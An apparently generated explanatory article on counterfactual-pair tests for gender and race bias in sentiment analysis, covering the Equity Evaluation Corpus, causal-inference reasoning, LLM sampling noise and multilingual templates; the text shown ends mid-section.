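# Counterfactual tests for bias in sentiment analysis: what changing one demographic variable can and cannot show

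## What is sentiment analysis, and what does it mean to call it biased?

Sentiment analysis is the automatic scoring of text for the attitude or feeling it expresses. A system takes in a piece of writing, such as a product review, a tweet or a news article, and outputs a number or label for how positive or negative the writing is, or for how strongly it expresses an emotion such as anger. Companies, governments and researchers run these systems on more text than people could read. Researchers have also tested whether the scores shift with the gender, race or nationality of the people a text mentions. They compare the scores of pairs of sentences meant to be identical except for the person mentioned, and treat a systematic difference as bias.

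### What goes in and what comes out

Sentiment analysis systems give their answers in different forms, and the form affects what a test can detect. The finest scale is a real number from 0 to 1. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) studied entries to a research competition that used this scale. Each system received a tweet and one of five dimensions: anger, fear, joy, sadness or valence (how positive a feeling is). It then estimated how intense that dimension was in the mental state of the tweet's author, from 0 (least) to 1 (most). A higher valence score means a more positive tweet, but a higher anger score means an angrier one, so whether a higher score is favorable depends on the task. Because the score describes the writer, the task for "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking" is to score the speaker's feelings,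 not the mother's.

*Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez, 2023) uses a coarser scale of five ordered classes, from 1 (very negative) through 3 (neutral) to 5 (very positive). This scale suits systems that learn from customer reviews, because the reviewers have already supplied star ratings.

Many commercial services return only the labels positive, neutral and negative. Microsoft's Azure Language service, which will drop its sentiment feature on March 31, 2029, attaches a number between 0 and 1 to each label. The number is the service's confidence in the label, unlike the score from the 2018 competition, which measures intensity. The three confidences add up to 1. A very mild complaint can therefore get 0.95 for "negative". The service labels a document by combining the labels of its sentences. Microsoft says that one negative sentence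 among neutral ones makes the document negative, and that a document with both positive and negative sentences is labeled "mixed".

Sentiment labels are often based on a numerical score. VADER, a widely used free program, scores text from -1 to 1, and *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health* (2025), a study of posts in online health communities, turned such scores into labels by counting everything between -0.1 and 0.1 as neutral. Under that rule, a post whose score changes from 0.02 to 0.08 stays neutral, while a smaller change from 0.09 to 0.11 turns a neutral post into a positive one. A system that outputs only labels can therefore appear unaffected by who is mentioned even if its underlying scores change.

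### How the systems work and who uses them

There are four main ways to make a sentiment system. The oldest uses a word list, or lexicon, which gives each word a positive or negative value, and the program combines these values into a score. Anyone can inspect which words produced the score, but word lists handle context badly, as *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) describes. A second method is to train a classifier on texts that people have labelled, so that it learns which words or other features go with each label. Many of the 2018 competition systems mixed these two methods, feeding lexicon values and neural-network representations of the tweet into one trained model. A third method is to fine-tune a language model such as BERT, which has already learned general patterns from a large body of text, by training it further on labelled examples. The newest method needs no training for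 the task, since the user prompts a large language model with the text and an instruction to classify it.

Older methods can still outperform prompting, the newest one. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?*, compared classifiers, fine-tuned models and prompted models on the same 1,274 Turkish shopping reviews, using three labels. The best fine-tuned model got 83.7% right. Logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, got 79.6%, and the best prompted model that answered every item got 77.3%. The prompted models went wrong mostly on neutral reviews. When Karakaş and Şimşek removed those from the scoring, the same prompted model rose to 90.8%, level with the fine-tuned one. The prompted models were fairly small ones with openly available weights, so the study doesn't show how the strongest commercial systems would compare. *Large Language Models for Subjective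 Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, reports that on texts about software engineering, large prompted models do better when labelled examples are scarce, and smaller fine-tuned models do better when there are enough.

The uses are just as varied. Economists at the US Federal Reserve apply sentiment analysis to the Beige Book, the central bank's regular collection of anecdotes about business conditions. *Do Anecdotes Matter?* (Du, Haberkorn and colleagues, 2026) found that the Beige Book's sentiment helps to estimate current growth and forecast recessions, even after accounting for past growth. *Parsing the pulse* (2025), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, similarly builds indices of growth and inflation from US news. Employers run sentiment analysis on staff messages in Slack and email. *Employee listening* (Green, 2026) reports that this can flag a drop in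 a team's mood but not the reason for it.

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has sought sentiment analysis for surveillance. According to The Intercept's *ICE Wants to Know If You're Posting Negative Things About It Online* (2025), the agency asked contractors to sort social media posts about it into positive, neutral and negative, and to report regularly how many were negative. ICE later bought Tangles, a monitoring tool that can run sentiment analysis on a particular person's posts, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE acquires cellphone location data and social media monitoring tools* (2026). The score of a single sentence may matter a good deal to a person whose post an investigator is looking at, though it hardly matters in an index that draws on a large body of news.

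### Three things that people call bias

The word "bias" covers at least three different faults in a sentiment system, and evidence of one is not evidence of another.

A system's score for a sentence may depend on who is mentioned. Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested the hypothesis that a system should give equal intensity scores to two sentences that differ only in the gender or race of a person mentioned. A system that scores a complaint about a woman lower than the same complaint about a man fails that standard. Scores may also depend on a person's politics. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) found that large language models generally assigned more negative sentiment to politicians of the right and far right than to those of the left and centre.

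A system may also be less accurate on texts written by some groups of people, whether or not the texts mention anyone. For example, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* that one popular emotion model detected anger in 25% of the General American English tweets that expressed none, and in 60% of such tweets in African American Vernacular English. To measure a gap in accuracy, researchers need to know the right answer for each text, so Dorn and colleagues had to recruit annotators who spoke the dialect. Researchers can compare a system's scores for two versions of a sentence without knowing the right answer. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did this with the 8,640 sentences of their test set, the Equity Evaluation Corpus, for which nobody knows the correct intensity scores.

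Bias toward the person a text mentions is easily confused with bias toward its writer or speaker. Kiritchenko and Mohammad motivate their work partly with the example of a customer support system that puts an angry man's call ahead of an equally angry woman's, which is a difference between speakers. Their test sentences, however, vary the person mentioned, and they say they do not examine accuracy on texts by different groups. Paired texts can also vary the writer's language, which is a different comparison from changing "boy" to "girl". *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that sentiment labels changed between dialect and standard versions of the same tweet in 15% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model.

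Finally, a system may lean towards positive or negative overall. Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy (2026), in *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification*, gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 250 positive and 250 negative French product reviews. Each model mislabelled 2 of the negative reviews and between 14 and 21 of the positive ones. Most of the mislabelled positive reviews came from satisfied customers who used a word such as "but" or "unfortunately". In Japanese, the three models showed no significant lean, while a smaller model of an older type leaned towards positive.

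Even the wording of the question can shift ratings toward positive or negative. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, had language models act as survey respondents and rate 213 news headlines. On a six-point scale, 39.9% of the ratings were positive. The share fell to 24.6% when the models had to choose between two arbitrary letters standing for positive and negative, and rose to 59.3% when the answer "No" stood for positive.

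None of this involves a demographic group, and a uniform lean is invisible to a test that compares two sentences. Write R for the score that a system gives, and suppose the system adds the same error c to every text. The difference between a sentence about a boy and a sentence about a girl is then

(R(boy) + c) − (R(girl) + c) = R(boy) − R(girl),

and the error drops out. Going further, a useless system that returned 0.5 for every text would show no difference between any two people. Equally, a system could lower its scores for texts about women, raise them by the same amount for texts about men, and show no lean at all on a balanced collection. The counterfactual tests address only whether the score depends on who is mentioned. A good result on them leaves open how accurate the system is, for whom, and which way it leans.

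### The counterfactual pair and the usual argument

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues use the example sentence "The conversation with that boy was irritating." Changing "boy" to "girl" gives "The conversation with that girl was irritating." The two sentences form a counterfactual pair, or contrastive pair, which is two texts meant to be identical except for a demographic attribute of a person they mention. The change in wording is called the edit. The pair is "counterfactual" because the second sentence is used to ask what score the system would have given if the person had been a girl and everything else had stayed the same.

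The usual standard is invariance: both members of the pair should get the same output. Suppose a system rates the valence of the sentence about the boy at 0.30 and the sentence about the girl at 0.26. The difference of 0.04 means that the system fails the standard on this pair. One pair proves little, since another might well differ in the opposite direction, so researchers look for a systematic difference across many pairs. When they find one, they commonly argue as follows.

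1. Within each pair, only the gender of the person mentioned changed.
2. The score changed, and across many pairs it tended to change in the same direction.
3. So gender caused the change in score.
4. So the system is biased.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues state this reasoning almost in full. They cite the computer scientist Judea Pearl, known for a mathematical theory of causation, for the idea that if only one input variable is modified at a time, one can be sure that any change in the output is due to that modification. If scores differ systematically between paired texts that vary in this way, they write, "we conclude that our model is biased". *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, makes a related argument about automatic scoring tools, including sentiment classifiers. Because the sentences of the Equity Evaluation Corpus come in minimal pairs, it argues, any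 statistically significant gap in score "must arise from the *metric itself*", meaning the scoring tool. This claim concerns the source of the gap, while "gender caused it" concerns which feature of the text triggered it. Both rest on the premise that nothing else in the text changed.

Anyone can check the change in score by running the system. The claim that gender caused the change depends on the edit having changed gender and nothing else that matters. Calling the change bias also requires a value judgement, because a difference is bias only if the two sentences ought to have received the same score. Kiritchenko and Mohammad express that judgement with the word "should" in their hypothesis, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues say that the two scores "should be equal". According to Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, a system that regularly attaches more negative sentiment to a minority group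 misrepresents that group, which they class as representational harm. If its predictions become less stable whenever a text mentions the group, it can also contribute to allocational harm, the unfair distribution of resources or opportunities. They add that the specific harm depends on how the score is used, since sentiment analysis is often one component of a larger application.

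## Why does changing one thing show what caused a change in score?

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023) write in *Bias Beyond English* that counterfactual evaluation "establishes causal attribution by modifying a single input variable". They cite Pearl for this reasoning, but it is much older than his work, and fuller versions state assumptions that this short one leaves out.

### The method of difference

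The philosopher John Stuart Mill called this reasoning the method of difference in *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive* (1843). If something happens in one case but not in another, and the two cases differ in only one circumstance, that circumstance is the effect, the cause, or "an indispensable part of the cause" of what happened. Mill's example is a man shot through the heart. We know the gunshot killed him because he was fully alive just before, and the wound was the only change.

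Suppose again that the sentence about the irritating conversation scores 0.30 with "boy" and 0.26 with "girl". By Mill's rule, the swap caused the difference or was part of the cause. For example, the system may lower the score only when "girl" appears together with "irritating", and give "The conversation with that girl was wonderful" the same score as the version with "boy". A single pair therefore shows the word's effect only in that sentence.

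Mill thought that two cases so closely matched seldom occur in nature, but that experiments produce them almost as a matter of course. The experimenter starts from a known state and quickly introduces one definite change. Mill's one remaining doubt was that the means of making the change, rather than the change itself, may have produced the effect. In a counterfactual test, the means is a new word, which can affect a score for reasons unrelated to gender or race. Mill expected further experiments to settle such doubts in most cases. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026), a fairness benchmark for language models, includes such an experiment, comparing the effect of inserting "White" or "Black" into a text with the effect of inserting "standing" in the same position.

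Statisticians later gave the idea a notation. Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, set out to specify what randomization adds to the study of causes, and Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, presented a simplified form of Rubin's model. It has a unit u, which is the thing under study, and two treatments, t and c. Y_t(u) is the response that the unit would give under t, and Y_c(u) is the response that the same unit would give under c. The causal effect of t on u, relative to c, is

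Y_t(u) − Y_c(u).

In a counterfactual test the unit is a sentence with a gap in it, and the treatments are the words that can fill the gap. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses a convenient notation for this, in which a template T combines the content C with an expression for the demographic value a. The two members of a pair are T(C, a) and T(C, a′). With R for the score, the edit effect for one pair is

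R(T(C, boy)) − R(T(C, girl)) = 0.30 − 0.26 = 0.04.

Holland stresses that an effect is always relative to an alternative. The 0.04 is the difference between the scores with "girl" and with "boy", so we can't tell from it whether "girl" lowered the score or "boy" raised it. Running the sentence with "child" would give two more comparisons, each with its own effect.

Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, the survey that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues cite, defines an intervention precisely. Pearl describes a system as a set of equations, one for each variable, each of which fixes the value of its variable from that variable's causes. To intervene on a variable X is to delete the equation for X, put a constant x in its place, and leave all the other equations as they were. Pearl writes this as do(X = x), and compares two interventions by the difference in the average outcome:

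E(Y | do(X = x′)) − E(Y | do(X = x″)).

In ordinary writing, whether a sentence mentions a boy or a girl depends on the writer's circumstances. A researcher who replaces "boy" with "girl" sets that word regardless of those circumstances and leaves the other words unchanged.

Changing only the person word measures that word's direct effect on the score, with the rest of the text fixed. The total effect would also include changes in the rest of the text, since a writer describing a girl might not have chosen "irritating" at all. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, measured both effects in a different task. They had a language model invent census records, changed a fictional person's sex, and looked at the income the model then generated. To measure the direct effect, they kept the occupation and the other details that came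 before income. To measure the total effect, they let the model rewrite the details that came after sex. Both effects were moderate, and the total effect varied more. The direct effect is the better measure for a sentiment system, because the writer chooses the adjective and the system only scores the text.

### Why a comparison of ordinary texts fails

Comparing the average scores of real texts that mention women and real texts that mention men doesn't show whether gender caused a difference, because the two collections differ in more than gender. Suppose a system ignores gender and gives every complaint a 2 and every piece of praise a 4. If 70% of the texts mentioning women are complaints, against 40% of those mentioning men, and the rest are praise, the texts mentioning women will average 2.6 and those mentioning men 3.2.

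| | Texts mentioning women | Texts mentioning men |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints (score 2) | 70% | 40% |
| Praise (score 4) | 30% | 60% |
| Average score | 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.6 | 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2 |

The averages differ by 0.6, apparently to the disadvantage of women. But if a researcher changes only the person's gender in any of these texts, the score stays the same, so the difference within every counterfactual pair is zero. For example, a complaint gets 2 whether it is about a woman or a man.

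The 0.6 is what Holland calls a prima facie causal effect. It compares the average responses of units that happened to receive different treatments. It equals the true average effect if the treatment, here gender, is independent of everything else that affects the response. In this case it is not, because there is what Pearl calls a "back-door path" between gender and the score. Perhaps many of the texts about women come from a complaints line with mostly female staff, and many of those about men come from a page of testimonials. The source of a text then influences both who appears in it and whether it is a complaint, so gender and score are correlated although neither affects the other.

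Pearl's remedy for observational data is to compare texts of the same kind. Both groups average 2 among complaints and 4 among praise, so the gap disappears. This works in the example because we know that only one thing about a text affects its score. Real texts also differ in length, topic, sarcasm, spelling and other ways, and an analyst who fails to adjust for one relevant difference may find a spurious gap. The analyst can't tell from the data whether any relevant difference has been missed. Pearl's principle is that every causal conclusion from observational data depends on some causal assumption that can't be tested with those data.

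Confounding of this kind can also hide an effect. If the system took 0.6 off the score of any text that mentions a man, the average for men would fall from 3.2 to 2.6, and a comparison of ordinary texts would show no difference between the two averages. A counterfactual test would show a difference of 0.6 in every pair. Chatzi and colleagues found something similar in their census records of fictional people, generated by Llama 3 8B. The men and women had exactly the same median income, but when the researchers changed each person's sex individually, most of the men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most of the women's stayed the same or rose.

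### Why software is an unusually good subject

Holland defines the effect of a treatment on a unit as the difference between the unit's response to that treatment and its response to an alternative. In most sciences, we can observe at most one of these responses. For example, a pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic program can't spend the same year on the old one. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

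Studies of hiring discrimination face this problem too, because an employer who has read a résumé can't read it afresh under a different name. Economists therefore run résumé audits, sending employers applications that are alike except for the name and counting the replies. The best-known audit is by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004). Summarizing such work in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) write that otherwise identical résumés received more callbacks with White-sounding names than with Black-sounding ones.

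A résumé audit estimates an average effect. The researcher assigns names at random, so the name on an application has no systematic connection with the quality of the résumé or the employer's disposition. The callback rate for applications with White-sounding names therefore estimates what the rate would have been if every application had carried such a name, and the same holds for Black-sounding names. In an invented example, the rates are 10% for White-sounding names and 7% for Black-sounding names, giving an estimated average effect of 3 percentage points. This result can't show which employers would have responded differently to the other name. A few employers may have strongly favored White-sounding names while most treated both alike, or some may have favored White-sounding names and a smaller number Black-sounding ones. More generally, Holland notes that when effects vary greatly between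 units, the average may be irrelevant to a particular unit.

A sentiment system is easier to study because the researcher can run it on both the sentence about the boy and the sentence about the girl, then measure the edit effect for each pair. Randomization is unnecessary because the two sentences differ only in the edit. If the program always returns the same score for the same text, researchers can tell whether the edit changed the score without a significance test. Statistical tests become useful when researchers want to generalize from the sentences they tried to other sentences.

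This doesn't fully solve the fundamental problem, because the two runs still happen one after the other. Holland lists two assumptions that let an experimenter test one unit twice. The response must not depend on when the test takes place (temporal stability), and the first test must not affect the result of the second (causal transience). Holland gives the example of a light switch. We readily believe that flicking it turned on the light, but we would hesitate if the light had already been going on and off by itself. For software, these assumptions become a set of practical conditions.

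The weights, the numbers a model learned in training, must be the same in both runs. In their work on cross-lingual transfer, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that models trained in the same way from different random starting points had similar accuracy but substantially different bias. They trained each model five times and took a majority vote. A test of one trained copy is therefore evidence about that copy, and retraining may change the result. A researcher testing a commercial service may not know whether the weights stayed the same, because the provider can replace the model behind an address that doesn't specify a version.

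The model's settings must also match across the two halves of a pair. Young and Matthews gave descriptions of patients in pain to 17 language models in 24 configurations, which differed in features such as numerical precision and whether the model reasoned before answering. The same reference patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration. Serving software, provider and prompt format also varied, so we can't attribute the whole range to the models and their settings. But the range is much larger than the differences they found between patients, and a careless change of configuration between the two halves of a pair could easily be mistaken for bias.

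The system being tested also includes any preprocessing. If a company's software replaces every name with a placeholder before scoring, swapping names cannot change the score, but a researcher who tests the model alone may find a difference that customers never encounter. Causal transience also requires a fresh chatbot session for each text, because in a shared conversation the second answer may depend on the first.

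Finally, the output must be reproducible, which is easy to check by scoring the same text several times. A word list or an ordinary trained classifier should give the same score each time, but a prompted language model often will not.

### When the model samples its answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities. So the same prompt can produce "negative" on one run and "neutral" on the next.

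Suppose a model chooses between two labels and gives "negative" a probability of 0.60 for both sentences in a pair, so the edit has no effect. If a researcher runs each sentence once, the labels will still differ with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. Now suppose the probability is 0.60 for the boy and 0.70 for the girl, a real effect of 10 percentage points. The labels will differ with probability 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 46%, which is slightly less often than when the edit had no effect. A raw count of changed labels is therefore nearly worthless here unless the researcher also knows how often labels change when the text does not.

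That background rate can be high. Young and Matthews cite measurements of language models making clinical decisions, in which rerunning the same prompt changed the decision in 2.5% to 23.7% of cases, depending on the model. They argue that a rate of changed answers below this "noise floor" cannot count as an effect of the demographic edit.

The most obvious way to remove random variation is to switch sampling off, so that the model always picks its most probable token. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) did this so that differences between its paired cases would reflect the added phrase. This helps, but results can still vary between runs. According to work that Young and Matthews cite, accuracy has varied by up to 15% across runs of models with nominally deterministic settings. Switching off sampling also hides effects too small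 to change the label, such as a fall in the probability of "negative" from 0.95 to 0.85.

Researchers who leave sampling turned on can run each text repeatedly and compare the shares of each label, but they may need many runs. If the true probabilities of a label are 0.60 for one sentence and 0.70 for the other, a hundred independent runs of each give a standard error for the difference of √(0.24/100 + 0.21/100), or nearly 7 percentage points, so the 10-point effect would hardly stand out. With a thousand runs of each, the standard error falls to about 2 points. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) drew ten samples per prompt in a study of medical questions and tested 24 combinations of edit, task and model. The change in output exceeded the model's sampling noise in 14 of them, but 12 of those 14 failed a stricter comparison with harmless rewordings, so the noise check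 alone is a weak test.

When the model's probabilities are available, the researcher can read them directly, for example 0.60 and 0.70, and subtract, rather than estimate them from repeated runs. Yang and colleagues base their most sensitive measures on such probabilities, which can show a shift even when the label stays the same. But they point out that some commercial models do not provide these probabilities, and that next-token probabilities mean little when the answer is a free-form paragraph rather than a label.

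Another approach keeps the randomness but makes it the same for both texts. Chatzi and colleagues use a sampler that adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the largest total. To learn what the model would have written after an edit, they change the text and reuse the random numbers from the original run. In one demonstration, they took a story Llama 3 had written about a sea captain named Lyra and changed her name to Maeve. With new random numbers, the new story departed from the original after a few words. With the original numbers, it followed the original for several sentences before diverging, and it ended happily instead of sadly. Since both of these runs used the same random numbers, the change of name must have altered the model's probabilities.

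In the two-label example, sharing the random number means drawing one number between 0 and 1 and using it for both labels. The boy's label is "negative" if the number is below 0.60, and the girl's is "negative" if it is below 0.70. The labels now differ only when the number falls between 0.60 and 0.70, which happens in 10% of draws, and the girl's label is always the negative one. If the two probabilities were equal, the labels would never differ.

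Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, worked out why this saves effort. They compared two models on the same prompts, and for a given prompt the algebra is the same when one model reads two texts. Write R and R′ for the two outputs, counting "negative" as 1 and the other label as 0. With separate random numbers the variance of the difference is Var(R) + Var(R′). With shared ones it is

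Var(R − R′) = Var(R) + Var(R′) − 2 Cov(R, R′).

The average difference is the same either way. If the outputs tend to rise and fall together, their covariance is positive and the variance of the difference falls. In the example it falls from 0.45 to 0.09, so a fifth as many runs give the same precision. Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer samples in their comparisons of models.

Setting the same random seed is enough for a one-word label, but not always for longer outputs. If researchers feed part of an earlier answer back in as input, as in the story of the captain, a generator restarted from its seed no longer lines up with the words it originally produced. Chatzi and colleagues store the generator's state at each step for this reason. Samplers with identical probabilities can also pair outcomes differently. The average effect in the example is 10 points under any of them,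 but the share of pairs with different labels was 46% under one scheme and 10% under another. That share depends partly on the sampler, so it is a poor measure of the model itself.

### When more than one variable changes

Once the system is held fixed and the noise is under control, the edit is the remaining weak point. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues pair "boy" with "girl" and rule out some alternatives that would change more than gender. "Woman" would also change age, "sister" would change the relationship to the speaker, and "lady" would change both age and register, meaning how formal or polite the word is. Suppose a valence score rises by 0.12 when "lady" replaces "boy". The edit caused the rise, but we can't tell from the two scores how much gender, age and register each contributed. Pearl notes that conclusions remain sensitive to a causal assumption however large the sample is. Ten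 thousand pairs of this sort would give a very precise estimate of the combined effect of all three changes, but they still wouldn't isolate the effect of gender.

Scoring intermediate words would help separate the effects of gender, age and register. If "boy" and "girl" both score 0.30, "woman" 0.34 and "lady" 0.42, then along this route gender contributes nothing, age 0.04 and register 0.08. But going from "boy" to "lady" through "man" and "gentleman" might divide the same 0.12 differently, because the size of the gender effect may depend on whether the person is a child or an adult.

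A factorial design deals with this by testing every combination of the variables. With two genders and two ages, the researcher runs the sentence with "boy", "girl", "man" and "woman". This gives the effect of gender separately for children and adults, and the effect of age separately for each gender. If the effect of gender is the same for children and adults, one number can describe both. If it differs, gender and age interact, and a single "gender effect" is at best an average of the two.

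Young and Matthews presented each clinical case under eight identities, one for every combination of four races and two sexes, and kept every other token of the prompt fixed. They also compared responses generated with the same random seed. Testing combinations made sense because earlier work on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 had found differences in recommended pain treatment between subgroups defined by race and gender together. In Young and Matthews' first study, no difference remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

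Tests that change one variable at a time can miss an interaction completely. Imagine these average scores on a five-point scale:

| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| White | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Black | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Start from the White man, as many audits do. Change the gender, and the score stays at 3.0. Go back and change the race, and again it stays at 3.0. Each test finds no bias, although the system marks down texts about Black women by 0.4. The size of the interaction is the gender gap among Black people minus the gender gap among White people:

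(2.6 − 3.0) − (3.0 − 3.0) = −0.4.

Averaging over race gives a gender effect of −0.2, which is not the effect for either race. Effects of opposite sign can also cancel, so the average effects of race and gender can both be zero even when the score changes in every pair.

One combined group can score lowest even if race and gender don't interact. If White women and Black men each scored 2.8 in the table, Black women would still have the lowest score, 2.6, but only because two separate effects of 0.2 added up. Young and Matthews mention an audit in which language models' advice was least favorable to Black women across 42 prompt templates. That finding matters for Black women whatever its explanation, but by itself it doesn't show whether race and gender interact.

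A factorial design can quickly become large. Four races, two sexes and three age groups make 24 versions of each sentence, and adding an attribute with two values makes 48. More versions mean more comparisons, and therefore more false positives. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons in their second study. Even with no real effects, the conventional 5% threshold would still have flagged about 69 of them, so they applied a correction. After it, none of the differences was significant.

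A factorial design can also separate the effects of variables only if the researcher can vary them independently. Mill met the same obstacle with Iceland spar, a crystal that splits light into two rays. To learn which of its properties causes the split, he would have needed a second substance that matched it in all properties but one, and he knew of none. English has separate words for a boy, a girl, a man and a woman, but no word that means "girl" and matches "boy" in everything else a language model may have learned about it, such as how often it occurs and which words appear near it.

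### The four steps from a difference to a verdict

Concluding from a changed score that the system is biased requires four claims, and the test's design establishes only the first.

1. The edit caused the difference. This follows if the same system processed both texts under the same conditions and the difference is larger than its scores vary on an unchanged text. No assumption about language or society comes into it.

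2. The demographic attribute caused the difference, and not some other feature of the edit. Here the researcher needs to know what the swapped words carry with them. A first name may signal class or age as well as race, and Yang and colleagues describe every such edit as a "compound treatment", which bundles the attribute with the wording that expresses it. There is a more basic objection too: Holland holds that a person's race or gender is not the sort of thing that can be a cause in this model.

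3. The difference is wrong. This is the value judgement in the usual argument, and no experiment can establish it. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues remark that requiring equal scores would make no sense for some tasks, such as detecting hate speech.

4. The difference holds and matters outside the test. A gap on short artificial sentences may shrink, grow or reverse on the texts that a system handles in use, and its consequences depend on what someone does with the score. Even the form of the question can matter. Young and Matthews cite an experiment on hiring, lending and medical triage in which asking a model to rank applications instead of rating them had effects comparable to those of changing the applicants' names.

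## How is a set of counterfactual pairs built and scored?

Most counterfactual tests of sentiment systems start from templates, which are sentences with blanks, such as "The conversation with [person] was [emotion word]". Filling the blanks with every combination of words from a few short lists produces thousands of sentences. The Equity Evaluation Corpus (EEC) is the standard example, and researchers have since adapted its design to other languages.

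### What the Equity Evaluation Corpus contains

Kiritchenko and Mohammad wrote eleven templates. Seven have blanks for both a person and an emotion word. Four of these take a word for a feeling, as in "I made [person] feel [emotion word]", and three take a word that describes a situation, as in "[Person] told us all about the recent [emotion word] events". The remaining four templates, such as "I saw [person] in the market", have no emotion word and serve as neutral sentences.

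The emotion words cover anger, fear, joy and sadness. Each emotion has five words for feelings and five for situations, all from Roget's Thesaurus and varying in strength, for example from "annoyed" to "enraged". Each emotion blank takes only one of these two types, so it has 20 possible fillers.

The blank for the person has 60. Forty are first names, ten for each combination of two races and two genders. Ebony and Alonzo are on the African American lists, for example, and Amanda and Adam on the European American ones. The other 20 are ten gendered pairs, mostly noun phrases such as "my sister" and "my brother", along with the pronouns "she" and "he". The total is

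7 × 60 × 20 + 4 × 60 = 8,400 + 240 = 8,640 sentences.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad checked the grammar by hand. Even in English, changing the person's gender in one template means changing two words, because "[Person] found himself in an annoying situation" needs "herself" when the person is a woman. When the competition teams ran their systems on the sentences, they knew only that the sentences came from a second test set "of unknown origin". They learned its purpose afterwards, so they could not tune their systems to pass.

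A frame is a template with its emotion word, if it has one, filled in. Seven templates can each be filled with any of 20 emotion words, and four have no emotion word, so there are 7 × 20 + 4 = 144 frames. Each frame gives eleven gender comparisons. Ten compare a female phrase with its male counterpart, such as "my mom" with "my dad". The eleventh compares the average score over all 20 female names with the average over all 20 male names. That makes 11 × 144 = 1,584 comparisons per system. Sentences with names make up two thirds of the corpus but supply only one gender comparison in eleven, so the gender result mostly reflects phrases like "my mom".

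Only the names signal race, so each frame gives a single race comparison, and there are 144 per system. These are not one-word pairs. Each one sets the average over 20 African American names x₁, …, x₂₀ against the average over 20 European American names y₁, …, y₂₀ in the same frame T:

D = (1/20) Σ R(T, xᵢ) − (1/20) Σ R(T, yⱼ).

This equals the average of the 400 score differences from swapping each name on one list for each name on the other. Opposite effects can therefore cancel within a comparison. If ten of the African American names scored 0.05 above all the European American names and the other ten scored 0.05 below them, D would be zero. Averaging also reduces the influence of individual names, so the race differences should vary less from frame to frame than differences between single phrases, and comparing the two spreads directly would be misleading.

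### Carrying the templates into other languages

For *Bias Beyond English*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues worked with native speakers to produce German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese versions. Translation took about four hours per language, and refining the process took about a week. The team reviewed 200 generated sentences in each language by hand, corrected the templates and word lists, and then repeated the full review.

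Much of the work was grammatical. In German, "the Turk" is "der Türke" as a subject but "dem Türken" after "mit" (with), so the program has to put each group word into the right case. In Spanish, adjectives agree with the person they describe, so an angry man is "enfadado" and an angry woman is "enfadada". Changing the subject's gender can therefore change the emotion word too, which makes a strict one-word edit impossible. Spanish also expresses some emotions only with "to be" and others only with "to have". The Japanese templates needed active and passive forms. Chinese has no agreement or inflection, but a literal translation of "found herself in" would sound odd, so the Chinese template means "was in a … situation".

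The second problem was choosing which groups to test and what to call them. American names would mean little in Japan. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues took Japanese minorities, such as Koreans and Okinawans, from works of sociology, and German immigrant groups from reports by official bodies and NGOs. For Spanish, they used first names that earlier research had linked to migrants and non-migrants. They had no comparable source for Chinese, so they tested only gender in that language.

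The German and Japanese corpora usually leave the majority group unmarked, because people seldom write "white people" outside particular settings. For example, the test for anti-Turkish bias compares "ihm" (him) with "dem Türken" (the Turk). Many of the racial edits therefore add a label, whereas the gender edits replace one label with another.

The EEC has 2,880 sentences with gendered phrases and 5,760 with names. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues list these sentence counts as the numbers of gender and race "pairs" for English. Each gendered pair takes two sentences, so the 2,880 sentences form 1,440 pairs.

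### Building pairs from real sentences

Template sentences are short and unlike most of what people write. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) found that small rewordings of them can change the measured bias considerably. The main alternative is to edit texts that people have written.

The simplest way to build a pair is to swap words from a list. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) did this with 192 gendered word pairs in student essays. But longer texts often mention the same person several times, and all the mentions have to change together. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (Lohia, 2022) gives the example "He and his friends are too jovial", where changing only "He" or only "his" leaves the pronouns mismatched. A text can also signal several attributes at once. "She is going to church" signals both gender and religion,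 so it has one variant with "he", one with "temple", and one with both.

Asyrofi, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *BiasFinder*, automated the process for sentiment analysis. Their program turns film reviews and tweets into templates. For gender, it works as follows:

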